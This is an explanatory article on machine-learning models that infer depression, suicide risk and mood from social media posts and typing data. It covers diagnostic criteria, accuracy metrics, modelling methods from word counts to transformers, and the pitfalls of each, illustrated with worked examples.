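# Predicting depression, suicide risk and mood from social media posts and typing data

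## What do these models try to infer, and from what data?

Researchers, technology companies and some schools use machine learning to estimate people's mental state from what they write online and how they type. The input may be several years of tweets, a single message in a support forum, or a log of the pauses between key presses. The output is usually a score, with a cut-off used to classify the person as depressed or not, or suicidal or not. Other systems track a person's mood from day to day.

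Researchers are interested in these models largely because many people with mental health problems never go to a clinic. In the 2025 national survey by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026), about 42% of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health treatment in that time. Many people who avoid clinics still post and type every day. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 that tried to use such data. Of these, 37 studied depression and 22 studied suicidality.

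### What clinicians mean by depression

No blood test or scan identifies depression. Clinicians diagnose it from symptoms, and in the United States they generally follow the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* of the American Psychiatric Association, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the criteria, which the 2022 text revision left unchanged. An episode requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, as a change from how the person functioned before:

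- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowing of movement that other people can see
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest, and most of the symptoms must occur nearly every day. They must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of life, and they must not result from a drug or another illness. To diagnose major depressive disorder rather than only a depressive episode, the clinician also rules out psychotic disorders and any history of mania.

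A diagnosis of depression requires five of nine symptoms, so people who have it can differ widely. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) points out that two patients with the diagnosis may not share a single symptom. (Any two sets of five must overlap on at least one of the nine, but the overlap may be sleep, with one patient having insomnia and the other sleeping too much.) There is therefore little reason to expect everyone with depression to write in the same style. A bereaved or newly bankrupt person may also be intensely sad, sleepless and without appetite. According to UpToDate, distinguishing such a response from a depressive episode takes clinical judgement, informed by the person's history and by cultural norms for expressing distress. A model given only posts has little of that history.

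In research, the reference standard is an interview. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, distinguish several kinds. A trained clinician conducts a semistructured interview, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), and can use judgement much as in ordinary practice. A lay interviewer conducts a fully structured interview by following a script. The MINI is also scripted, but its designers meant it to be quick and to err on the side of including people.

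Interviews take time, so clinics and researchers often screen with a questionnaire first. The most common one in general practice is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Each item covers one DSM symptom, and respondents rate how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Total scores range from 0 to 27. Mild symptoms start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20, and the usual cut-off for a positive screen is 10. Negeri and colleagues pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. When they compared the PHQ-9 with semistructured interviews, they found that a cut-off of 10 or more correctly classified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it.

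The cut-off found in any one study is less reliable than it looks. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which covers the same 100 studies, the score that worked best within a single study ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Half of those studies had 28 or fewer cases of depression, and a threshold tuned on so few people partly reflects chance. Tuning a machine-learning model on a small sample carries the same risk.

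A positive screen is also not a diagnosis, because the questionnaire cannot separate symptoms of depression from the same symptoms with another cause, such as a physical illness. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) found that 788 of 8,301 American adults (9.5%) reached the cut-off score of 10. After they allowed for the questionnaire's errors, their central estimate for major depression was around 4%, with a wide margin of uncertainty. They write that counting everyone who reaches the cut-off can overstate prevalence by a factor of two to three.

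Researchers have validated the SCID and the PHQ-9 by testing how well their results agree with clinical diagnosis. Much of the data used in social media models has not been tested this way.

### Mood and disorder

Mood can change within an hour, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how they feel at that moment, sometimes several times a day. WHO's *Depression* distinguishes the disorder from "regular mood changes". A depressive episode lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. A single desperate message is some evidence of the writer's mood when they wrote it, but it isn't enough by itself to show that symptoms have lasted two weeks.

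Shani and Stade review evidence that depression is a matter of degree, that people move above and below the diagnostic threshold from week to week, and that symptoms too mild for a diagnosis still come with impairment. They recommend that researchers train models on severity scales instead of yes-or-no labels. Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 63 had sorted people or posts into two classes.

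### Suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths

"Suicide risk" can refer to the risk of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), a suicide attempt, or death by suicide. These outcomes differ greatly in frequency, and most people who attempt suicide survive. From its 2025 survey, SAMHSA estimated that 13.9 million American adults (5.3%) had seriously thought about suicide in the past year and 2.3 million (0.9%) had attempted it. The shares were higher among adolescents aged 12 to 17, at 10.3% and 2.9%. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, report a provisional count of 48,789 deaths by suicide at all ages in the same year.

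These figures imply that for every person who died by suicide, about 60 made an attempt and roughly 340 had serious thoughts of it. The ratios are rough because the survey relies on self-report and leaves out people in institutions, but no plausible correction would bring the three numbers close together. A model that recognises suicidal thoughts well may therefore be of little use for identifying the few people who will die by suicide.

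In the suicidality papers reviewed by Chancellor and De Choudhury, some researchers tried to detect whether a person was having suicidal thoughts, some tried to predict whether a person would attempt suicide, and one group tried to predict whether users of mental health forums would later move towards suicidal ideation. Another group tried to distinguish posts that express suicidal thoughts from posts that only discuss suicide, such as news items or campaign messages.

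### Posts and keystrokes

Of the 75 reviewed studies, 68 used language in some form, and about half also looked at how often someone posts, at what hours, and how much they interact with others. The data therefore often show when people are awake and whom they talk to, as well as what they write. Thirty studies used data from Twitter, 13 from Reddit, 13 from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, and six from Facebook. Fifty-four studies used data in English.

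Keystroke metadata is the timing and type of key presses without the words. A log might show that someone pressed a letter key, pressed another 180 milliseconds later, paused for two seconds and then hit backspace four times. Nobody could reconstruct the message from the key types alone. Researchers have a clinical reason to study this data, because slowed movement and poor concentration are symptoms of depression and both could plausibly change how a person types. Researchers can often gather public posts without contacting the people who wrote them, but recording keystroke timing requires software that runs while the person types, such as a replacement phone keyboard.

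### How a typical study proceeds

To detect depression from Reddit posts, a team first collects posting histories, either by downloading public ones or by asking volunteers to share their accounts.

A model also needs labels that record which people count as depressed. The 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed varied widely in how they got these labels, and many combined methods. Of these, 27 relied on human judgement, usually from annotators who read the posts, and 25 used communities and networks, for example by counting a post in a depression forum as a sign of depression. In 17, researchers searched for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". In 14, participants completed a screening questionnaire, and one study used diagnostic codes from medical records. Posting in a forum and announcing a diagnosis are proxy labels, which stand in for a clinical assessment.

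The team also needs a comparison group. In 23 of the studies, this group consisted of users picked at random from the platform. When cleaning the data, researchers in 28 studies dropped accounts that fell below an activity threshold, such as a minimum number of posts, so their results apply to people who post a fair amount.

The team then turns each history into features a computer can compare, such as counts of particular words, and an algorithm learns from the labelled examples how to combine them into a score. The reviewed studies used anywhere from seven to more than 15,000 features. Finally, the team tests the model on data held back from training. A participant-level split keeps all of one person's posts in either the training data or the test data. Without it, a model can score well by recognising the habits of people whose posts were in the training data. External validation is a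 harder test that uses data from people, places or platforms not used to build the model.

### Four claims a model might support

If a model flags a student's 2 a.m. post saying "I can't do this anymore," the flag could represent any of four claims. Evidence for one claim does not support the others.

The claim that a post expresses distress is about the text, so careful readers can check it by reading the post in context and judging whether the student who wrote it is despairing, quoting a song or complaining about a chemistry assignment. If several readers' judgments match the model's output, that is decent evidence for the claim.

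Some models try to infer whether a person currently has a disorder. This is a claim about the person's condition over at least two weeks, and checking it takes an interview or at least a validated questionnaire. People can express distress without having a disorder, as when they are grieving, and many people with depression post only holiday photographs. Yet Chancellor and De Choudhury found 25 studies that inferred the account owner's condition by classifying individual or aggregated posts.

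To test a forecast that someone will come to harm, researchers have to score people, wait, and record what happens to them. A paper on "predicting depression" need not involve the future, because in machine learning to "predict" means to estimate something unknown, which may lie in the present or the past. A current diagnosis of depression can't replace follow-up either. Depression raises the risk of suicide, but WHO estimates that 5% of all adults live with depression, and the great majority of them will not die by suicide.

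Whether flagging a person helps them depends on what somebody does with the flag. A platform might show the person a helpline number, a school might call a student's parents, and an emergency service might send police to the door. A mistaken helpline message does very little harm but a mistaken police visit can do a lot, so the same model could do good in one setting and damage in another. A model's accuracy, however high, doesn't show whether flagging helps. To find that out, researchers need to compare people whose flags led to action with similar people whose flags did not, ideally assigning people to the two groups at random.

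### How researchers measure accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, ten have depression according to a clinical interview. A model gives each person a score and flags those above a cut-off.

| | Has depression | Does not have depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The 18 people in the top row who do not have depression are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 8 of 26, or 31%. A flagged student would want to know this figure, which drops as the condition becomes rarer. The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition, here 10%.

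Accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, is 80% in this example, but a model that never flagged anyone would reach 90%. This is why researchers seldom rely on accuracy when a condition is uncommon. The PHQ-9 is a fairer comparison. At the sensitivity and specificity Negeri and colleagues report, it would catch eight or nine of the ten and raise 13 or 14 false alarms.

Computer scientists often report F1, which combines positive predictive value (they call it precision) and sensitivity (they call it recall) in one number:

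F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 in the table is 0.44, but F1 depends heavily on the proportion of people in the test set who have depression. If the model were tested on 50 people with depression and 50 without, at the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. F1 would rise to 0.80 even though the model had not improved. Many research datasets contain a far higher proportion of people with the condition than any school or platform does, so an F1 from such a dataset is a poor guide to how the model would perform in those settings.

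Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off, since a lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve), which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The ten people with depression and the 90 without form 900 possible pairs, and if the person with depression has the higher score in 792 of them, the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not change with the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a given cut-off would produce.

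### A short history

The idea that word choice reflects mental state is older than social media. In the 1990s the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as negative emotion or first-person pronouns. In 2004 Stephanie Rude, Eva-Maria Gortner and Pennebaker reported that depressed students used "I" and negative words more often in their essays than students who had never been depressed. Social media gave researchers far more of this kind of material. For *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues recruited Twitter users through crowdsourcing, used a standard questionnaire to find those with depression, and examined their posts from the year before its onset. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*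 (2013), De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz explored whether tweets could supplement surveys in tracking depression across populations.

Questionnaires limited such studies to people willing to fill them in, and other groups soon turned to public statements of a diagnosis, which they could collect by the thousand. Shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same data, then gave the field common benchmarks. In 2015 the CLPsych workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology ran one on Twitter users who had stated a diagnosis of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Its later tasks covered the urgency of forum posts and suicide risk. The eRisk competition, which began in 2017, released Reddit users' posts in chronological order and penalised teams for recognising depression late. Since about 2023 much of the work has moved to large language models, which can rate a single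 post or a long series from written instructions alone. In CLPsych's 2024 task, teams used such models to find the passages in a person's posts that supported a given rating of suicide risk.

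## How does a model turn posts into a score?

The methods in this field differ in how much of a text survives its conversion into numbers. To compare them, suppose that an invented user called Ana writes three posts in one week:

- Monday: "I am not sad, just tired."
- Wednesday: "My sister texted: I hate my life."
- Friday: "Great, awake all night again. Love that."

Most readers would conclude that Ana is tired and sleeping badly, that her sister is unhappy, and that Friday's "great" and "love" are sarcastic. Tiredness and poor sleep are two of the nine DSM symptoms of depression, and a diagnosis requires five. Reaching even these conclusions requires recognizing a negation, a quotation and sarcasm.

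### Counting words

LIWC, the word-counting program from the 1990s, has a word list, or dictionary, for each category, and a category's score is the share of a text's words that appear on its list. Ana wrote 20 words:

| Category | Matching words | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| First person singular | I, my, I, my | 20% |
| Negative emotion | sad, hate | 10% |
| Positive emotion | great, love | 10% |
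| Health | tired, life | 10% |

The method's main advantage is that anyone can check its figures by hand. But half of the first-person words counted for Ana are her sister's, and her sarcasm counts as positive emotion. The method also mishandles negation. According to *Cognitive-Linguistic Indicators of Depression in Online Communities* (2026), "I am not sad" gets much the same negative-emotion score as "I am sad". LIWC counts words like "not" in a separate category, but it doesn't connect the "not" to the "sad".

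Researchers count words because some counts differ, on average, between people with and without depression. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared the Facebook posts of 114 emergency-department patients who later had a depression diagnosis in their records with those of 569 patients who did not. Of the LIWC dictionaries tested, first-person singular pronouns were most strongly associated with a later diagnosis, but the association was weak (a standardised regression coefficient of 0.19). Many people write "I" often for other reasons. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), an anxiety classifier flagged a post about procrastination, apparently because the post was self-critical and about a tenth of its words were first-person pronouns.

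Shares are also unstable in short texts. One more "I" would raise Ana's pronoun score by about four percentage points. Eichstaedt and colleagues left out anyone who had written fewer than 500 words.

### Topic models

LIWC's lists contain only the words their compilers thought of. A topic model builds its own lists from the data. The standard one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced as a "generative" model, meaning that it starts from a story about how documents come into being:

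1. Each topic is a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A topic about illness gives "hospital" a high probability and "guitar" a low one.
2. Each document has its own mix of topics, such as 70% illness and 30% family.
3. To produce each word, the writer draws a topic at random from the document's mix and then draws a word at random from that topic.

Nobody writes this way, but the story can be run backwards. Given only the documents, a program looks for the topics and mixes that would make those documents likely. Blei and colleagues used an approximation known as variational inference. Another common method, Gibbs sampling, begins by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. It then revisits the words one at a time and reassigns each, with probabilities in proportion to

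(n_dk + α) × (n_kw + β) ÷ (n_k + Vβ)

where n_dk is the number of other words in document d that currently belong to topic k, n_kw is the number of times word w belongs to topic k elsewhere, n_k is the total number of words in that topic, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The small constants α and β keep any probability from reaching zero. A word therefore tends to join topics that are already common in its document and already contain other copies of it. After many passes, words that keep turning up together end up in the same topic.

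Eichstaedt and colleagues extracted 200 topics from 949,530 Facebook statuses. Each topic is only a list of words, which people must interpret. The researchers read "tears, cry, pain" as depressed mood and "miss, much, baby" as loneliness. One of the topics most strongly associated with a later depression diagnosis was "hospital, pain, surgery". The researchers note that people with depression visit emergency departments more often, but the topic could equally reflect the physical illnesses that bring people to hospital rather than any symptom of depression.

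The next step is to work out how much each person uses each topic. The usual formula is

use of topic by person = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

with the sum running over all words. The second term is simply the share of the person's words that are this word. The first comes from the fitted model. If "tired" makes up 0.8% of the words in a distress topic and 0.2% of those in an everyday-life topic, and the two topics are equally common, then p(distress | tired) is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8.

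Suppose the model has only these two topics. Analysts usually drop very common words before fitting a topic model, and here that removes "I", "am", "not", "my", "just", "all", "again" and "that". Ana has ten words left, each making up a tenth of her text, with these invented values of p(distress | word):

| sad | tired | hate | awake | night | life | texted | sister | love | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
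| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The values add up to 5.0, so Ana's use of the distress topic is 0.1 × 5.0 = 0.50, and her use of the everyday topic is the other 0.50. A logistic regression then turns topic use into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × use))

With b₀ = −3 and b₁ = 4, the model gives Ana a 27% probability of depression. It would give 10% for someone whose use of the distress topic was 0.20.

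In practice, models have far more weights to estimate. Eichstaedt and colleagues added 5,381 words and two-word phrases to the 200 topics, which gave them about eight times as many features as patients. With so many features, a regression can fit its training data perfectly by fitting coincidences. To limit this, they used a ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the error that the program minimises. A weight then grows large only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

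LDA ignores word order, and in Ana's case "not" was removed before the calculation began. Her sarcastic "great" and "love" wrongly lower her use of the distress topic, which would be 0.59 without them. Two-word phrases can recover some negations, but Eichstaedt and colleagues kept only phrases that at least 20% of their sample had used, and "not sad" may well be too rare. Change over time is also lost when a program pools all of a person's posts, though researchers can recover some of it by scoring separate periods, as this team did with six-month windows.

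### Convolutional networks

A convolutional neural network (CNN) preserves word order over short distances. It first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, chosen so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. A filter then slides along the text and produces one number for every run of h neighbouring words:

c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b)

Here x_{i:i+h−1} stands for the vectors of the h words starting at position i, joined end to end. The filter's weights w form a list of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The constant b shifts the total, and f is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training determines the values of w and b.

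For a small example, let each vector have two numbers, one for negation and one for sadness. (The numbers in real vectors have no such neat meanings.) Let "not" be (1, 0), "sad" (0, 1), "tired" (0, 0.6) and every other word (0, 0). A filter two words wide with weights (−1, 0, 0, 1) and b = 0 takes the sadness of the right-hand word and subtracts the negation of the left-hand word. On Monday's post it gives:

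| Window | w · x | c |
|---|---|---|
| I am | 0 | 0 |
| am not | 0 | 0 |
| not sad | −1 + 1 | 0 |
| sad just | 0 | 0 |
| just tired | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Max pooling keeps only the highest value, 0.6. If Ana had written "I am sad, just tired", the window "am sad" would have produced a 1, so this filter distinguishes the two sentences. A real network has hundreds of filters of different widths, and a final layer combines their pooled values into a probability.

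Each filter covers only a few words at a time, so it can miss context. In "I am not at all sad", the last window is "all sad", and the filter gives it a 1. To attribute "I hate my life" to the sister, a single filter would have to span the six words from "sister" to "life", and the training data would need enough similar examples to teach it. The model can detect some irony. One filter can respond to "awake all night" and another to "love that", and the final layer can learn that the two together are a bad sign. But max pooling discards the positions of the phrases, so the result would be the same if Ana wrote about being awake all night in one paragraph and loving a film in the next.

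### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network works through a sequence in order and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The steps can be words in a post or whole posts in a person's history. The best-known version, long short-term memory (LSTM), stores its summary in a memory c_t and uses "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, to control what enters and leaves it. At each step t, with new input x_t and previous output h_{t−1}, it computes:

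- the forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)
- the input gate: i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)
- the output gate: o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)
- a candidate for the memory: g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)
- the new memory: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t
- the new output: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training determines the weights W, U and b.

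Suppose one entry in the memory tracks distress, the forget gate stays at 0.5, and the candidates for Ana's three posts are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Training has set the input gate to 0.5 for posts about the writer and 0.1 for posts about somebody else. The memory after Monday is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. After Wednesday it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18, and after Friday it is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.39. With the posts in reverse order and the same gates, the final value is 0.32, because the forget gate halves the contribution of Friday's post twice. A person who is getting worse can therefore get a higher score than a person who is recovering, even if they write the same posts in a different order.

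The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant with two gates and no separate memory:

- the update gate: z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)
- the reset gate: r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)
- the candidate: g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_g)
- the new output: h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ g_t

The update gate sets the balance between the old state and the new candidate state, and the reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into that candidate. A GRU has fewer weights to learn than an LSTM, so training it takes less computation.

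Neither set of equations includes the time between posts, so Ana's posts would get the same score whether she wrote them in one evening or over three months, although the diagnostic criteria depend on symptoms lasting two weeks. One remedy is to include the time since the last post in x_t. Another is to shrink the old memory by a factor such as e^(−days ÷ 7), which leaves 75% of it after a two-day gap and about 1% after a month. Neither provides information about what happened while she wasn't posting. Recurrent networks also suit the long series of key presses that researchers use to infer mood from typing.

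### Transformers and language models

In a recurrent network, information from the start of a long text has to survive many updates to affect the end. A transformer lets every word draw directly on every other. For each word i, it computes a score for how relevant each word j is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the word's vector with a weighted average:

new vector for word i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j ÷ √d)

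The model computes q, k and v by multiplying each word's current vector by three learned tables of numbers, and d is the length of q and k. If "hate" in Wednesday's post had scores of 2 for "texted", 1 for "I" and 0 for "life", and no other words counted, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "hate" would then contain a good deal of information about who was speaking. A transformer repeats this operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers.

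So a transformer can represent negation at any distance within its input, as well as quotation and irony, but a given model may not do so correctly. For *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), human annotators checked a language model's labels and found that it had wrongly marked awareness campaigns, jokes, metaphors and stories about other people as signs of the writer's own distress. It also tended to miss suicidal thoughts in short posts and in posts that expressed a wish to die indirectly. Irony is particularly difficult because the clue may lie outside the text. Ana's Friday post, for example, would be sincere if she were an amateur astronomer.

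Researchers adapt these models to depression in two main ways. One is fine-tuning, which takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language and trains it further on labelled examples. A popular starting point is MentalRoBERTa, a medium-sized transformer with additional training on 13.6 million sentences from mental health forums on Reddit. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the habits of whoever labelled the examples. *Menta* (2025), which describes a small language model that runs on a phone, reports that fine-tuning brought the model's predictions into line with "the annotation conventions of the dataset". Matching those conventions raises test scores, but it improves the detection of depression only to the extent that the conventions identify depression correctly.

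Prompting leaves the model unchanged. In a zero-shot prompt, the researcher gives the model the post and instructions, such as to rate depression from 0 to 1. A few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. The model generates its rating as text, so a rating of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that seven in ten people with that rating have depression. Researchers have to check this by testing the ratings on people whose condition they know.

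### Finding evidence for each symptom

Many recent systems fill in a questionnaire on the person's behalf, item by item, looking for posts to support each answer, instead of producing one overall verdict. They usually use the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), which is validated and has 21 items, each scored from 0 to 3.

In one eRisk task, systems ranked sentences by their relevance to each BDI-II item. A sentence counted as relevant if it was on the topic and revealed the writer's own state, even when that state was good (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). Monday's post would be relevant to the sadness item because it suggests the writer was not sad. Human judges often disagreed about which sentences qualified. Of 517 candidate sentences on suicidal thoughts, at least two of the three judges accepted 377 and all three accepted 300. Of 553 candidates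 on feelings of being punished, at least two judges accepted 111 and all three accepted 33.

A sentence can resemble a symptom without being about the writer at all, which is the problem that Manduru and Domeniconi (2026), in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, set out to solve. Their system works in stages:

1. A language model goes through each post and extracts the shortest first-person passage that expresses a BDI-II symptom, with a confidence rating.
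2. A program throws out any passage that does not occur word for word in the post, which catches invented quotations, and any with a confidence below 0.70.
3. For each symptom, a selection rule keeps a small set of passages that cover the different things the person wrote, and drops near-repetitions.
4. The language model judges whether any of the selected passages describes the user's own state. If none does, the item scores 0. Otherwise the model chooses a score from 0 to 3.

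For Ana, this should produce "tired" for the fatigue item and "awake all night again" for the sleep item, and leave out the sister's message. The system would find no evidence for the other 19 items and leave them blank. Earlier systems scored such items as 0, as if an unmentioned symptom were absent. Ana's posts don't mention her appetite, so they can't show whether it has changed.

The extraction stage still makes mistakes, which the final check is meant to catch. One user who worked with children at a mental health clinic wrote "they get really violent", and the extraction stage took this as evidence of the user's own agitation. It also took a disclaimer in a discussion of tax as a sign of worthlessness.

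The selection rule mattered more than the final check. When Manduru and Domeniconi skipped selection and passed every extracted passage to the scoring step, the scores rose with the number of passages (a correlation of about 0.5), even though the number of passages was almost unrelated to the severity users had reported (about 0.02). Someone who often mentions a subject is not necessarily worse off than someone who mentions it once. Selecting a varied subset of passages raised the share of answers that exactly matched the user's own in all three datasets, but the full system still matched only about 35%.

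### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Language models can also explain their ratings, but a coherent explanation can leave out much of the evidence. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, asked mental health professionals to mark the passages that expressed depression in 1,017 posts. They then had three leading models of early 2025, all since superseded, explain the signs of depression in the same posts. GPT-4.1 rated all the explanations, including its own, and scored them above 4.9 out of 5 for coherence. The explanations mentioned only 45% to 62% of the passages that the professionals had marked. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4.1's explanations slightly more coherent but lowered the share of marked passages they mentioned from 62% to 58%.

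Bolegave and Bhattacharya call this coverage "faithfulness", but it measures whether a model cites the same evidence as an expert. A model could do that perfectly while basing its rating on something else. An explanation is more text from the same model, and training makes that text plausible without ensuring that it lists the features that determined the rating. A model might rate Ana as depressed because of the word "hate" and then write a sensible paragraph about fatigue and insomnia. It helps somewhat to have the model write its reasoning first, because the reasoning can then influence the rating, but the text may still leave out what mattered most.

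Changing the input can test a model's explanation of its rating. If deleting "tired" from Monday's post barely alters the rating, then tiredness was not the reason, even if the explanation cites it. Logistic regression doesn't need such a test, because its score is a sum of visible parts. For example, Ana's use of the distress topic added 4 × 0.50 = 2.0 to her score. Systems that retrieve evidence are partly transparent. Manduru and Domeniconi's scoring step receives only the selected passages and the posts they came from, so a reader knows which posts could have affected a score, but not which words in them did.

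### From posts to a person

A model that scores posts one at a time needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a model gives Ana's three posts 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and the 0.8 is wrong because the model mistook her sister's words for Ana's. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.8. If Ana also wrote 97 harmless posts that score 0.1 each, the average drops to 0.11, but the maximum stays at 0.8 because it depends only on the misread post.

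Averaging the scores of a person's posts can hide a few serious posts among hundreds of ordinary ones, while taking the highest score makes a false alarm more likely the more the person writes. If a model wrongly gives a high score to 1% of harmless posts, and its errors are independent, someone with 500 harmless posts has a 99% chance of getting at least one false high score. Researchers have tried many compromises, such as counting the posts that score above a threshold, joining all the posts into one long document, or training a neural network to learn how much weight to give each post.

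Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *WPG-MoE*, compare every post in a person's history with template sentences for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and keep roughly the closest eighth. A separate branch divides the full history into eight consecutive segments and averages the posts within each, which preserves slow changes in mood. They found that six existing detectors were better at identifying people who announced a diagnosis or showed symptoms over a sustained period than people with only a few intense posts among many irrelevant ones. They therefore gave their system several sub-networks, suited to different patterns of evidence, and let it weight them differently for each person.

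Filtering posts by symptom can make the score less accurate. When Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, kept only the posts that resembled BDI-II symptoms, the system's error roughly doubled. The filter kept posts in which users without depression wrote sympathetically about it, and dropped bland posts that would have helped identify some users with depression.

In Chiu's final system, MentalRoBERTa turns each post into 768 numbers, and the system keeps a running average of these across the person's posts. It adds two numbers representing how many words and posts the person has written so far, and a small network converts all 770 into a probability. The amount of writing was informative in Chiu's training data, where users with depression had typically written about 2.6 times as much text as the comparison group at any given point. Losada and Crestani assembled an earlier Reddit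 collection by a similar method, described in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. In that collection, users with depression wrote less than the comparison group, averaging 362 posts and comments compared with 638, and theirs were shorter. A model that learned from Chiu's data to treat a long history as a warning sign would therefore be misled on Losada and Crestani's.

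Some mistakes occur before the system applies any rule for combining posts. In Chiu's validation data, nine users without depression got probabilities above 0.97 in every version of the system. They had written with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Three users with depression never got a probability above 0.30.

### The cost of deciding late

A system that monitors people as they post also has to decide when it has seen enough. Losada and Crestani tested two simple approaches: classify everyone after a fixed number of messages, or keep adding messages until the model's confidence passes a threshold. To compare them they devised the early risk detection error (ERDE), which eRisk adopted. After k messages from a person, a decision costs:

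- c_fp for a false alarm
- c_fn for a missed case
- lc_o(k) × c_tp for a correct alarm, where lc_o(k) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k−o))
- 0 for correctly raising no alarm

ERDE is the average cost over everyone in the test, so lower is better. The cost of a missed case is normally 1, and c_tp is also 1, so a very late alarm is as bad as no alarm. Losada and Crestani suggest setting the cost of a false alarm to roughly the share of people in the data who have the condition. Chiu's evaluation used 0.13, so one missed case counts as much as nearly eight false alarms.

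The number o sets the deadline. In ERDE50, where o is 50, the penalty for a correct alarm is almost 0 after 8 messages, 0.007 after 45, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. In ERDE5, the penalty is already 0.95 after 8 messages. Suppose ERDE50 is used to score a system on four people. Two have depression, and the system flags one at message 8 (penalty 0) and the other at message 60 (penalty 1). The other two don't have depression, and the system flags one (penalty 0.13) but not the other (penalty 0). The ERDE50 score is the average of the four penalties, 0.28.

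This scoring favours systems that raise many alarms. In Losada and Crestani's test on 406 people, the method with the best ERDE50 raised an alarm as soon as the model's confidence passed 0.5. Its precision and recall imply about 42 correct alarms and 63 false ones. Waiting for the first 500 messages gave about 35 correct alarms and 24 false ones, with a better F1 but a worse ERDE50. Whether catching about seven more people sooner is worth about 39 more false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged, but a single constant in the formula fixes this trade-off in advance.

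The scale is also easy to misread, because an ERDE of 0.10 looks like a small error but is about what a system would get by flagging nobody. In the 2025 competition, where about 11% of users belonged to the depression group, systems that flagged everyone scored around 0.10 on ERDE50, and one that found almost nobody with depression scored 0.11. The best system scored 0.03.

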